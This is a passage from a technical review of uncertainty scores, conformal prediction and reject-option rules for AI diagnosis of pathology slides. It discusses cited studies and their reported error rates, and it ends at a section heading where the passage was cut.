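Most of these contrasts are very coarse, such as blood cells against colon tissue. The AUROC of 0.98 for blood cells from a second laboratory is not necessarily a good result, because a system that withheld those images might be withholding many correct answers. Meleti and Nirschl tested SNGP only as an anomaly detector. To show that it is usable as an uncertainty score, they would have had to compare the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions.

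### Thresholds from training slides alone: a 2022 study

In earlier work on dropout, researchers often picked their thresholds after looking at the test data's uncertainty scores. Dolezal and colleagues wanted thresholds that a hospital could apply to slides nobody had labeled. They trained a network to tell lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma on 941 slides from a public archive.

The researchers' software ran the model on each tile 30 times, using the mean of the outputs as the tile's prediction and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. It discarded tiles whose uncertainty was above a first threshold and averaged the rest to get a prediction and an uncertainty for the slide. It used a second threshold to determine whether the slide's result counted as confident. They set both thresholds by repeatedly holding back part of the training slides and maximising the sum of sensitivity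 and specificity for detecting errors.

For the score to be usable, these thresholds had to work unchanged on other slides. The team tried them on two outside lung collections, and then on cancers of the same two types from other organs:

| Test set | Accuracy without uncertainty scores | Accuracy of confident results | Share with a confident result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, several institutions (416 patients) | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
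| Lung, Mayo Clinic (186 patients) | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |
| Squamous cell, other organs (700 slides) | 98.6% | 99.8% | 66.0% |
| Adenocarcinoma, other organs (2,456 slides) | 76.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% |

The ranges for the lung collections include models trained on fewer slides, while the accuracies come from models trained on the full set. The evidence from stored slides is still strong, because the thresholds were used unchanged at new institutions and the confident predictions were more accurate in every group.

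The score was much less effective when neither diagnosis could be right. The team ran the model on 4,015 slides of cancers from outside the lung, and it gave a confident result on 862 of them (21.5%), classifying 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma. The score worked much better on ambiguous tissue. When the team generated artificial tissue halfway between the two lung cancers, at most 0.8% of those slides got a confident result. That test was easier because the team had added such slides to the training data with random labels. Still, the difference is what one would expect if dropout detects uncertainty between two diagnoses better than it detects slides where neither applies.

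Two problems could limit the method in routine use. The software discards uncertain tiles first, so if 950 of a slide's 1,000 tiles are uncertain, it calculates both the diagnosis and the slide's uncertainty from the other 50. The benefit also disappeared when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. Even in the largest of those experiments, the rarer cancer had only 26 slides, so the cause could be the imbalance or the shortage of examples.

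### The 2023 benchmark

Mehrtens and colleagues asked which uncertainty estimator works best when the clinic or scanner changes. Using 50 lymph-node slides from five Dutch clinics, they compared a single network against dropout, test-time augmentation, ensembles and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight and samples from it. They tested a weak shift, in which the clinics were new but used a scanner model from the training set, and a strong shift, in which the scanner models were also new.

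The researchers withheld a growing share of the most uncertain tiles and averaged the balanced accuracy on the rest. For the new clinics, the results were:

| Method | Weak shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.935 | 0.964 |
| Dropout, ten runs | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Test-time augmentation, ten copies | 0.931 | 0.961 |

All three alternatives helped when the scanner changed, but only dropout beat the single network under the weak shift. Mehrtens and colleagues concluded from all their experiments that ensembles, including ensembles of the other methods, generally gave better uncertainty estimates, and that no other method had a consistent advantage. With every method, withholding the most uncertain tiles raised accuracy at both familiar and new clinics.

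They also simulated wrong labels at the edges of the tumour outlines, where pathologists tend to disagree. Ensembles were again more robust.

The benchmark supports ranking tiles by uncertainty, but its tests on slides from new clinics were not very demanding. The averages were higher at the new clinics than at the familiar ones, so those slides may have been easier. The team also ranked tiles within each test set, which shows that errors are concentrated among the uncertain tiles but not that a threshold chosen at one clinic would work at another.

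### Ensembles of foundation models

An ensemble built on one foundation model lacks any information that model's features leave out. Two studies from 2026 therefore combined five foundation models and trained a separate classifier on each.

*When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging the predictions of five models on seven slide-level tasks. Averaging usually improved accuracy slightly but did not consistently improve calibration or the ranking of errors. The researchers then built a score from the entropy of a prediction pooled according to how many models agreed, and the variation among predictions for different parts of the slide. On a task with 30 types of brain tumour, the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones was 0.651 for the best single model, 0.587 for plain averaging and 0.778 for the new score. On a bladder cancer task, the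 new score reached only 0.584. The researchers did not fix a threshold and apply it to new slides, so they have shown only that the score can help rank correct answers above wrong ones.

Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, did test thresholds. In deep mutual learning, the classifiers train together. Each one is penalised for a wrong diagnosis and also for differing from the others:

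$$L^{(k)} = -\log p^{(k)}_y + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} \text{KL}\big(p^{(j)}\,\Vert\,p^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $p^{(k)}_y$ is the probability that classifier $k$ gives to the true diagnosis $y$, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The full method also pulls the classifiers' slide features toward one another. The researchers prove that a slide's model uncertainty can't exceed $(K-1)/K^2$ times the sum of the disagreement penalties. The proof is correct, but lower model uncertainty isn't always better, because classifiers can learn to agree without learning anything about a rare disease. The researchers themselves warn that too much agreement may harm the uncertainty estimate. Their score is total entropy, which is also high when all five classifiers are unsure.

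They evaluated the method on 10,013 prostate biopsies from the PANDA collection and on two collections of lymph-node slides, CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17. On PANDA, a wrongly graded slide had higher uncertainty than a correctly graded one in about 83% of pairs. On CAMELYON17, the figure was about 70% for the better of the two versions. When they trained that version on CAMELYON16 and tested it on CAMELYON17, the figure rose to about 83%.

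Thresholds were set by withholding between 5% and 50% of the validation slides and choosing the cutoff with the best F1, a measure that combines the share of cancers a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. The same thresholds were then applied to held-out slides. On PANDA, the full method had the highest F1 after withholding, and it gained more on the held-out slides than on the validation slides. On CAMELYON17, every method improved on the validation slides, but only the two versions of mutual learning kept any improvement on the held-out slides, while dropout, the ordinary ensemble, SNGP and the other baselines did not.

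The failures may partly reflect how the team divided CAMELYON17. They put every patient who had a slide with outlined tumours into the test set, so its mix of cases probably differed from that of the validation set. A hospital could have the same problem if its mix of cases differed from the developers'. SNGP also had a low F1 on CAMELYON17 before withholding, at 69.1% against 77% to 81% for all the other methods, although it had been among the best on PANDA.

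The results of mutual learning are promising, but the benefit may come from using a variety of foundation models rather than from training them to agree. Mutual learning used five foundation models, while the dropout model and the ordinary ensemble each used one. The team also averaged five classifiers trained independently on the five foundation models, but left that version out of the uncertainty tests. Another limitation is that 49 CAMELYON17 slides with blur, poor staining, ambiguous tumour or treatment effects were excluded, although these are natural candidates for withholding predictions. The held-out slides came from the same collections as the validation slides, so the thresholds were not tested at a new hospital, unlike those of Dolezal and colleagues.

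The extra computation is manageable. On one graphics processor, Tchokponhoue and colleagues needed 153 seconds per slide with one foundation model and 345 seconds with five. The time rose less than fivefold because they had to find and cut out the tissue only once.

### When the errors are not the uncertain cases

Sunitha and Vellingiri expected dropout to identify their lung model's mistakes. They ran the model 20 times on each of 2,250 images of adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and benign tissue. The averaged prediction was right on 2,136 images and wrong on 114. Mean uncertainty was 0.0269 for correct predictions and 0.0261 for wrong ones, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely.

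Withholding by such a score is little better than withholding at random. If a laboratory withheld the 225 most uncertain images, it would expect to catch about 11 of the 114 errors. The other 103 would be among the remaining 2,025 answers, so the error rate would still be 5.1%. According to a figure caption in the paper, uncertainty cleanly separates the errors, but the text and the numbers contradict this, and the text withdraws the earlier claim.

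Sunitha and Vellingiri attribute the result to their training methods, which included softened labels and blended images. These methods kept the model's confidence low on both easy and hard images, which reduced the variation between runs. Dropout also changed the outputs very little. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not retrain the model to test them.

The study has weaknesses. It used single images instead of whole slides, and it split the data into training and test sets only once. The dataset's creators made its images by altering a smaller number of originals, so the training set may have contained near-copies of test images. This probably inflated the accuracy and could have affected the uncertainty scores too.

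Even so, the result matters because the setting is so close to that of Dolezal and colleagues. Both teams used the standard deviation across dropout runs, and nearly all the errors in the newer study were confusions between the same two lung cancers. A good result for dropout on one network therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on another, so developers have to compare the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions for each model they plan to use. Entropy might have worked better in the newer study, because the model's ranking of the images suggests that most of the confusions lay close to the boundary between the two cancers, where entropy would be high. Sunitha and Vellingiri propose entropy as a next step but have not yet tested it.

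## Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

Developers tuned most of the thresholds described so far. Dolezal and colleagues, for example, chose the values that best separated right from wrong answers on held-back training slides. Tuning can work well, but a hospital using a tuned threshold doesn't know in advance how many errors to expect. With conformal prediction it does, under one assumption about the slides. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of the diagnoses the system cannot rule out, and makes the lists long enough that a chosen share of them include the true diagnosis. Papers on conformal prediction call this share "coverage", but this report calls it the containment rate to avoid confusion with the share of cases a system answers.

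### From calibration slides to a cutoff

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a finished model and a calibration set of $n$ slides with known diagnoses that the developers kept out of training. The model runs on each calibration slide $x_i$, and the software scores how little probability it gave to the true diagnosis $y_i$:

$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

If the model gave the true diagnosis 90%, the score is 0.10. If it gave only 20%, the score is 0.80. The developers choose an error level $\alpha$, the share of sets that may miss the true diagnosis, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff $\hat q$ is the score in position

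$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new slide $x$, the prediction set includes every diagnosis $c$ that scores no higher than the cutoff:

$$C(x) = \{\,c : 1 - p_c(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration slides and an error level of 5%, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new slide includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

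The proof assumes that the calibration slides and the new slide are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 slides could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of patients meet this condition. Ignoring ties, the new slide's score for its true diagnosis is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. The set includes the true diagnosis exactly when that score ranks in the first 95, which has a probability of 95%. This probability doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a poor model needs larger sets to achieve it.

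The 95% containment rate is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Each set of 99 slides gives one cutoff, whose long-run containment rate will be a little above or below 95%. For about one calibration set in 20, the rate will be below 91%. With 1,000 slides instead of 99, the standard deviation of this rate falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7.

The error level $\alpha$ also sets a minimum number of slides. With fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ slides, the formula gives a position beyond the last score, and only the full list of diagnoses keeps the guarantee. The minimum is 19 slides for an error level of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

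### One diagnosis, several or none

If the set holds one diagnosis, the system can report it as the automated result. If it holds several, the system can't separate them at the chosen error level, and it can either withhold its result or show the pathologist the list. An empty set means that no diagnosis was probable enough, which is also a reason to withhold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, has the system abstain if the set is empty or larger than a chosen limit. The limit is one for a system that has to name a single diagnosis.

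The lung model with two diagnoses shows how the sets depend on the cutoff:

| Slide | Adenocarcinoma / squamous cell | Set at a cutoff of 0.80 | Set at a cutoff of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adenocarcinoma | 95% / 5% | Adenocarcinoma | Adenocarcinoma |
| Ambiguous tumour | 60% / 40% | Both | Empty |
| Lymphoma | 95% / 5% | Adenocarcinoma | Adenocarcinoma |

With two diagnoses and one cutoff, a system can produce empty sets or sets of two, but not both. The likelier diagnosis always qualifies at a cutoff of 0.5 or more, and at most one diagnosis can qualify below that. The cutoff falls below 0.5 when the model is more accurate than the error level requires. If a model is right on 98% of slides and the developers allow 5% of sets to miss the correct diagnosis, the method returns empty sets, which count as misses, to bring the miss rate up to about 5%. The sensible remedy is to set a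 stricter error level.

The lymphoma gets a single, wrong diagnosis at either cutoff because the prediction set depends on the same softmax probabilities as before. Conformal prediction adds a stated error rate for slides like those in the calibration set, but no new information about the tissue.

Other scores can replace one minus the probability without affecting the guarantee. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduced one designed to produce more single-diagnosis sets while keeping the average set small. *Towards Reliable Few-Shot Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models via Conformal Prediction* compared several methods on two datasets, using models adapted with only a few labeled examples, and the simple score of one minus the probability performed best overall.

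### The errors the guarantee does not limit

A hospital that acts only on single diagnoses needs to know how often those are wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover this. Suppose the lung model reads 1,000 in-scope slides at a 5% error level, returning one diagnosis for 600 and both for 400. A set with both cancers can't miss, so all 50 or so misses fall among the 600 single answers. Selective risk is therefore 8.3%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the general relation for two diagnoses, where an empty set always misses and a full set never does:

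$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single diagnosis})}$$

Developers can only estimate the two probabilities on the right before running the system. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises studies that keep only the single-diagnosis sets to raise accuracy, because conformal prediction can neither guarantee nor control the accuracy of those sets. It recommends methods designed for selective prediction instead.

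Such methods bound the selective risk, which is the error rate among slides above a confidence threshold. In the simplest case, the developers fix the threshold in advance, and the model then answers $m$ calibration slides without a mistake. They can claim with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below $r$ if $(1-r)^m$ is at most 0.05. Claiming a risk below 1% therefore requires 299 answered slides with no errors. The bound also assumes that future slides resemble the calibration slides.

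*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), which is not about pathology, argues for bounding the error on single answers when an application needs one answer per case. On a task with 20 classes and a 20% error level, its conformal sets averaged 4.77 classes, too many to act on automatically. The formula for its guarantee limits the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. In the lung example, wrong answers make up 5% of all cases but 8.3% of the cases the system answers. A supplier who advertises a "5% error rate" could mean either measure.

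The error rate for one disease can be much higher than the average. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare cancer, the sets could miss all 50 and still contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each diagnosis separately, using only the calibration slides with that diagnosis, so that the counting argument applies within each one. The minimum number of calibration slides then applies to each diagnosis, and a hospital may not have 99 slides of a rare cancer. Separate calibration also doesn't help with a disease missing from the list.

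Slides from a new hospital are usually not exchangeable with those used for calibration, so the guarantee no longer holds. The hospital can restore it by recalibrating with its own labeled slides. If the model is less accurate there, its prediction sets will be larger and the system will withhold predictions more often.

### Prostate biopsies in 2022

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested most of these situations. They trained a model on 6,951 biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm, calibrated it on another 837 and tested it on 794 from the same laboratory and scanners. They calibrated separately for benign and cancerous biopsies, at an error level of 0.1%.

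Without conformal prediction, the model made 14 errors, missing ten cancers and raising four false alarms. With it, the system made one error, calling a cancer benign. It withheld its result on 175 biopsies (22%), including 28% of the benign ones and 14% of the cancers. Selective risk was 1 in 619, or 0.16%. At most 14 of the 175 withheld results would have been wrong, so at least 161 were withheld unnecessarily, about 12 for each error avoided.

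The calibration set was too small to support a 0.1% error level, which requires at least 999 biopsies of each kind. It had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. The paper's description of the method implies that the software ruled out a diagnosis only when a biopsy scored worse than every calibration biopsy with that diagnosis. Under exchangeability, this would wrongly exclude the true diagnosis for about one cancer in 367 and one benign biopsy in 472. The results were good and fit these rates, with one miss among 354 cancers and none among 440 benign biopsies. But the defensible error rate for cancer is closer to 0.3% than 0.1%. Even that is approximate, because the 837 calibration biopsies came from only 123 men and biopsies from the same man tend to be alike.

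Grading was much harder. For the 354 cancers, Olsson and colleagues accepted an error level of 33%, because a panel of specialists had defined consensus as agreement by two-thirds of its members. The system gave a single, correct grade for 49% of the cancers. At an error level of 20%, this fell to 37%, while the share given a set of several grades that included the correct one rose from 20% to 43%. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the system's sets included 65% of the specialists' individual grades at the 33% error level and 83% at the 20% level. The size of the sets therefore roughly reflected how much the specialists disagreed.

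The guarantee failed when the equipment changed. The researchers had 449 biopsies scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. When they trained on the Aperio images and tested on the Hamamatsu ones, the sets at every error level missed the true diagnosis more often than allowed. The sets were also invalid on 330 biopsies from the Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were new.

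A standard statistical test could detect these changes by checking whether the new results had the same distribution as those in the calibration set. It needed only 49 biopsies for the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger. A laboratory could therefore discover early that the stated error rate no longer holds, though it would still have to recalibrate.

The last test used 179 biopsies with rare cancers or benign conditions that mimic cancer. The model alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction, the system made three errors and withheld its result on 143 biopsies (80%). Because it gave only 36 single answers, its selective risk was 8%, about 50 times the rate on ordinary biopsies. In two of the three errors, the system mistook Cowper's glands, which are small normal glands, for cancer. It gave no other single answers for benign mimics.

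Olsson and colleagues describe an empty prediction set as a typical sign of a slide very different from the training data. None of the 179 biopsies in their test produced one, and every warning came from a set containing both diagnoses.

### TRUECAM

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, combined conformal prediction with a filter for anomalous slides. Their system, TRUECAM, distinguishes lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. It can work with several models, but the researchers most closely examined Inception-v3, a conventional network. They added a spectral-normalised Gaussian process to make its confidence fall as inputs get further from the training data.

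TRUECAM also discards ambiguous tiles. The researchers sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their features. One cluster came mostly from slides of adenocarcinoma, another came mostly from squamous cell carcinoma, and the third was mixed. They removed the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of the tiles, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 2.8% on the original collection and 8.1% on a second one, whereas removing the same number of tiles at random lowered it. A pathologist who examined two slides found that the ambiguous areas mostly showed inflamed lung, supporting tissue or dead tissue, which don't help tell the two cancers apart.

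The researchers calibrated conformal prediction on 100 patients from a public archive and tested it on another 89, repeating this with 20 trained models and 500 random splits per model. At a 5% error level, TRUECAM withheld results for about 15 of the 89 patients, and the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than four. Selective risk was therefore about 5%.

At a 1% error level, the researchers report that the version without tile removal had an error rate of 1.9% among single answers, down from 12.5% with no withholding. They describe this as an improvement from roughly one error per eight patients to one per 100, but 1.9% is about one in 53. The figure of one in 100 may refer to all patients, including those for whom the system gave no answer. The researchers also report that this version gave a correct single answer for seven more patients than a dropout model did, an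 increase of 23.4%, which implies about 37 correct single answers among the 89 patients. An error rate of 1.9% among single answers would then mean about 0.7 errors per 89 patients, or just under 1%.

So to reach this error rate, the system withheld its result for more than half of the patients. On the second collection, where the researchers recalibrated with 100 local patients, the same calculation shows that the system gave a correct single answer for only about 66 of 316. The small calibration sets probably contributed, because with 100 patients and a 1% error level, the cutoff is the highest of the 100 scores, and a single unusual patient can make the system withhold its result for many others.

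In one test of TITAN, a foundation model that analyses whole slides, conformal prediction produced empty sets because the 5% error level was too lenient. TITAN's error rate was already below 5%.

### When half the slides are anomalous

To test the filter, Zhang and colleagues collected 218 slides of non-cancerous lung tissue taken from near a tumour. A laboratory could plausibly send such a slide to the system by mistake, and neither of the two diagnoses would be right. The researchers mixed equal numbers of anomalous and in-scope slides and aimed for 95% containment. Containment was 47.7% without the filter and 93.1% with a filter strict enough to catch 98% of the anomalous slides.

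The first number looks like a dramatic failure of the model, but it probably follows from the design of the test. If no valid diagnosis exists for an anomalous slide, every set for such a slide counts as a miss, whatever it contains. Half the slides then have a containment rate of 95% and the other half have a rate of zero:

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.475$$

The methods section does not specify how the researchers scored anomalous slides, so this is an inference, but a strong one. An earlier version of the study, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), used completely different anomalies (tumours of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus and eye), and its containment rate without a filter was 0.478. The two figures would be unlikely to match so closely if the result depended on how the model responded to the tissue.

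The recovery fits the same arithmetic. The filter also removed 13.1% of in-scope slides, counting both those the model would have diagnosed correctly and those it would not. Out of 1,000 in-scope and 1,000 anomalous slides, 869 in-scope and 20 anomalous slides would remain. If the prediction sets included the true diagnosis for 95% of the remaining in-scope slides and none of the anomalous ones, containment would be 0.929, close to the reported 0.931.

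The 0.477 figure therefore does not measure harm to patients. For an anomalous slide, a set with both cancers counts as a miss, even though the system would withhold the result and a pathologist would see the slide. A single diagnosis is the dangerous outcome, but containment counts both as misses. The figure also depends on how common anomalies are. If they made up 1% of slides, containment without any filter would be about 94%.

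The share of in-scope slides lost is more informative, and it varied with the model and the anomalies. In the earlier version, catching 99% of the tumours from other organs removed 39% of the in-scope slides. Foundation models were better at separating non-cancerous lung tissue from in-scope slides. The distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.983 with UNI and 0.993 with CONCH, compared with 0.960 for the best Inception-v3 score. When the filter was tested together with the next step, it removed 13.0% of in-scope slides with UNI and 5.1% with CONCH.

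### Allowing for the anomalies that pass the filter

Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter threshold chosen in testing may let through more anomalies in practice. To compensate for those that pass, TRUECAM uses conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction. It replaces "the set misses the true diagnosis" with a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the set grows. Developers could, for instance, give a missed cancer a loss of 1 and a wrong subtype a loss of 0.3. The set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least $1-\rho$, and the developers choose the smallest $\rho$ for which

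$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\rho) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R(\rho)$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration slides. The expected loss on a new slide is then at most $\alpha$. If the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this gives the same cutoff as before. With 99 slides and a 5% error level, it allows four misses, which again puts the cutoff at the 95th smallest score.

TRUECAM uses the simple loss but includes anomalous slides in the calibration data. The software searches for the $\rho$ at which the mixture reaches 95% containment. In the example above, 889 slides pass the filter and the target allows about 44 misses. If all 20 anomalous slides are misses, only 24 misses are left for the 869 in-scope slides. The software therefore has to reduce the in-scope error rate from 5% to 2.8% by making the sets longer, so more in-scope patients get both diagnoses and go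 to a pathologist. The same may happen to some of the remaining anomalous slides, although this doesn't improve the containment rate.

The guarantee now requires the whole mixture to be exchangeable, so anomalies must be as common among future slides as in the calibration data, and of a similar kind. If twice as many anomalies arrive, 40 will pass the filter and containment will drop to about 93%. If none arrive, the system will withhold predictions for in-scope patients with no benefit. If every set for an anomalous slide counts as a miss, no cutoff can reach 95% containment when anomalies make up more than 5% of the slides that pass.

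In the researchers' tests, the filter and risk control kept containment close to 0.95 across a range of mixtures, though the sets grew larger as anomalies became more common. Removing either part lowered containment substantially. This is good evidence that the method works when the developers know the mixture. Hospitals would rarely know it, because they would have to estimate how often all kinds of anomalies occur, including diseases they have not yet seen.

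### Patients of different sex and race

Prediction sets that contain the correct label for 95% of all patients could do so less often for some groups. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy and average set size between the best- and worst-served groups. Compared with the ordinary network, the version with tile removal reduced the accuracy gap between racial groups by 38.1% on the archive and 78.3% on the second collection. At a 10% error level, it reduced the gap in set size between racial groups by 42.2% and 27.4%, respectively, and between the sexes by 51.6% and 73.0%. With foundation models, the gaps were smaller or similar in most comparisons.

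These are relative reductions, and the groups were uneven in size. The archive had 678 White patients, 98 in a combined "other" category, and 165 whose race was unknown. Equal set sizes also don't guarantee equal safety, since one group's short lists could be wrong more often. Checking this requires the containment rate and selective risk for each group, which the paper's fairness analysis does not measure. Developers could calibrate each group separately, as Olsson and colleagues did for each diagnosis, but at a 1% error level this requires at least 99 patients per group.

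The researchers also tested TRUECAM on 3,123 lung slides from a hospital in Hong Kong, using part of them for training, and on five collections of other cancers, one of which included 46 types. Foundation models performed better with TRUECAM in 15 of 16 comparisons on the Hong Kong slides and in 65 of 80 on the other collections. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the stated error rates would hold for 46 diagnoses.

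### Longer lists of diagnoses

With more than two diagnoses, a set can narrow the choice without settling it. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, applied split conformal prediction to models that used slides, gene activity or both. They calibrated on 1,000 patients for each cancer and aimed for 90% containment. The results, averaged over the models, were:

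| Task | Accuracy of the top answer | Containment rate | Average set size | Sets with one answer | Wrong top answers with the truth in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, a genetic change | 59.6% | 90.2% | 2.0 of 3 | 23.6% | 75.7% |
| Breast, subtype | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.0 of 4 | 31.0% | 72.6% |
| Lung, biopsy site | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.6 of 3 | 1.4% | 87.3% |
| Lung, tumour site | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.5 of 3 | 3.3% | 84.8% |

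The models met the target on average in all four tasks, but those for the lung tasks did so by ruling out few possible answers. A system that reported a result only when a single answer remained would have withheld it in about 98.6% of the biopsy-site cases.

Hu and colleagues call the last column the rescue rate and see it as evidence of a meaningful safety net. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate follows almost entirely from the other figures. For a fixed containment rate, it equals

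$$\text{rescue rate} = \frac{\text{containment rate} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

At 90% containment, a model with 60% accuracy has a rescue rate of 75%, while a model with 45% accuracy has a rescue rate of 82%. The lung tasks have the highest rescue rates because their models were the least accurate and their sets included most of the options.

A list can still be useful to a pathologist. In one breast cancer case, the model gave 36.8% to a subtype with low levels of the protein HER2 and 36.4% to the true subtype, which is HER2-negative. The top answer would have wrongly suggested that the patient was eligible for a drug for HER2-low cancers. The prediction set included both subtypes and a third, "indeterminate", which is a clear signal to test for HER2 again. The results are less reassuring for rare conditions because the researchers excluded any class with under 8% of the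 cases.

Skin biopsies are a harder test because they have many possible diagnoses. The Digital Pathology Association's *Conformal predictions address diagnostic ambiguity to improve dermatopathology lesion classification* (2026), a conference abstract from October, describes PathAssist Derm, a research tool that sorts skin slides into 17 classes. Its developers trained it on 11,543 slides and limited each prediction set to three diagnoses. Five pathologists then labeled 519 other slides. On the 407 slides with a consensus diagnosis, the tool's top answer matched it 74.3% of the time and the prediction set included it 89.8% of the time.

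Showing at most three diagnoses keeps the lists readable but removes the guaranteed error rate, because if the cutoff admits five, the true diagnosis may be one of the two that the software drops. The 89.8% is therefore only a measurement on these slides, and it excludes the 112 without a consensus, which were probably the hardest. The sets did reflect some of the disagreement among pathologists. On 56 slides where they split three to two, the set also included the minority's diagnosis 64.3% of the time.

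## What withholding costs in coverage, and when the cost is worth paying

A system can meet almost any error level if it gives predictions for few enough slides. How strict that level should be depends on how much harm a wrong result does and how much it costs to have a pathologist read the slide instead. Conformal prediction and threshold tuning don't determine the right level.

### Chow's rule

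Suppose a wrong automated result costs $C_e$, a pathologist's review costs $C_r$ and a correct automated result costs nothing. If the model has a chance $e(x)$ of being wrong about slide $x$, answering costs $e(x)\,C_e$ on average, while withholding always costs $C_r$. The system should therefore answer only if

$$e(x) \le \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Under Chow's rule, named after Chi-Keung Chow, an early researcher on character recognition, a system withholds a prediction when the expected harm from an error is greater than the burden of a review. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the system may answer when its chance of error is at most 5%. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the limit is 1%. With two possible diagnoses, the system withholds only if an error is worse than two reviews, because the more likely diagnosis is wrong at most half the time. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx,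 Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on systems that can withhold predictions and traces it back to 1970.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a probability falls. If the cost ratio is 0.2, cancer probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both are above 80%. Miscalibration therefore does harm only when it moves a slide across the cut-off.

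In many laboratories, a pathologist would still sign off each automated result, so a correct answer has a cost $C_c$ too. The limit then becomes

$$e(x) \le \frac{C_r - C_c}{C_e - C_c}$$

If signing off takes 30% of the effort of a full review and catches no errors, the 5% limit drops to about 3.6%, because automation saves less work and so justifies less risk.

A laboratory may find it hard to judge how much worse an error is than an extra review, but know that its pathologists can review 100 extra slides a day. It can then withhold results on the 100 slides with the highest chance of error. This implicitly sets how many reviews it treats as worth doing to avoid one error. If the withheld slide with the lowest chance of error has a 2% chance, the laboratory is acting as if avoiding one error is worth about 50 reviews.

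### Missed cancers and fallible reviewers

A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the two need separate limits. Suppose avoiding a miss is worth 500 manual reviews and avoiding a false alarm is worth 20, and let $p$ be the chance that the slide shows cancer. Withholding a result leads to one review. Calling the slide benign has an expected loss of $500p$ reviews, so the system should do so only when $p$ is at most 1/500, or 0.2%. Calling it cancer has an expected loss of $20(1-p)$ reviews, so $p$ has to be at least 95%. The system withholds its result when $p$ is between these limits.

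The lower limit is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of the slides a system clears contain cancer, developers would need 1,497 cleared slides with no missed cancers. The figure of 500 is also a judgement, and it could reasonably differ between a slow-growing prostate cancer and an aggressive lymphoma.

So far the reviewer has always been right. If the pathologist has a chance $h(x)$ of misreading the slide, withholding costs $C_r + h(x)\,C_e$, and the system should answer if

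$$e(x) - h(x) \le \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same rule for passing a case from one model to another. Passing the case on is worthwhile when the expected drop in errors exceeds the cost of using the second model.

For missed cancers, allowing for pathologists' mistakes barely changes the cut-off. If pathologists miss 5% of the cancers they review, the cut-off for calling a slide benign rises from a 1 in 500 chance of cancer to 1 in 475. The effect can be much larger on borderline slides. Suppose the model has a 42% chance of assigning the wrong grade and the pathologist has a 40% chance. A review would reduce the chance of error by only two percentage points. If one error counts as much as 20 reviews, a review is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by at least five points, so the system should answer even though it is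 close to guessing. A pathologist who can order another stain or consult a colleague may do far better, but the review then takes more time and resources.

Using this rule requires an estimate of $h(x)$. One approach is to train a second model on past cases to predict when the pathologist will be right, then compare its confidence with the diagnostic model's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) points out that the diagnostic model is then trained without accounting for the expert's strengths and weaknesses, so it may devote capacity to slides the expert would read well anyway.

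### Why the rule fails on anomalous slides

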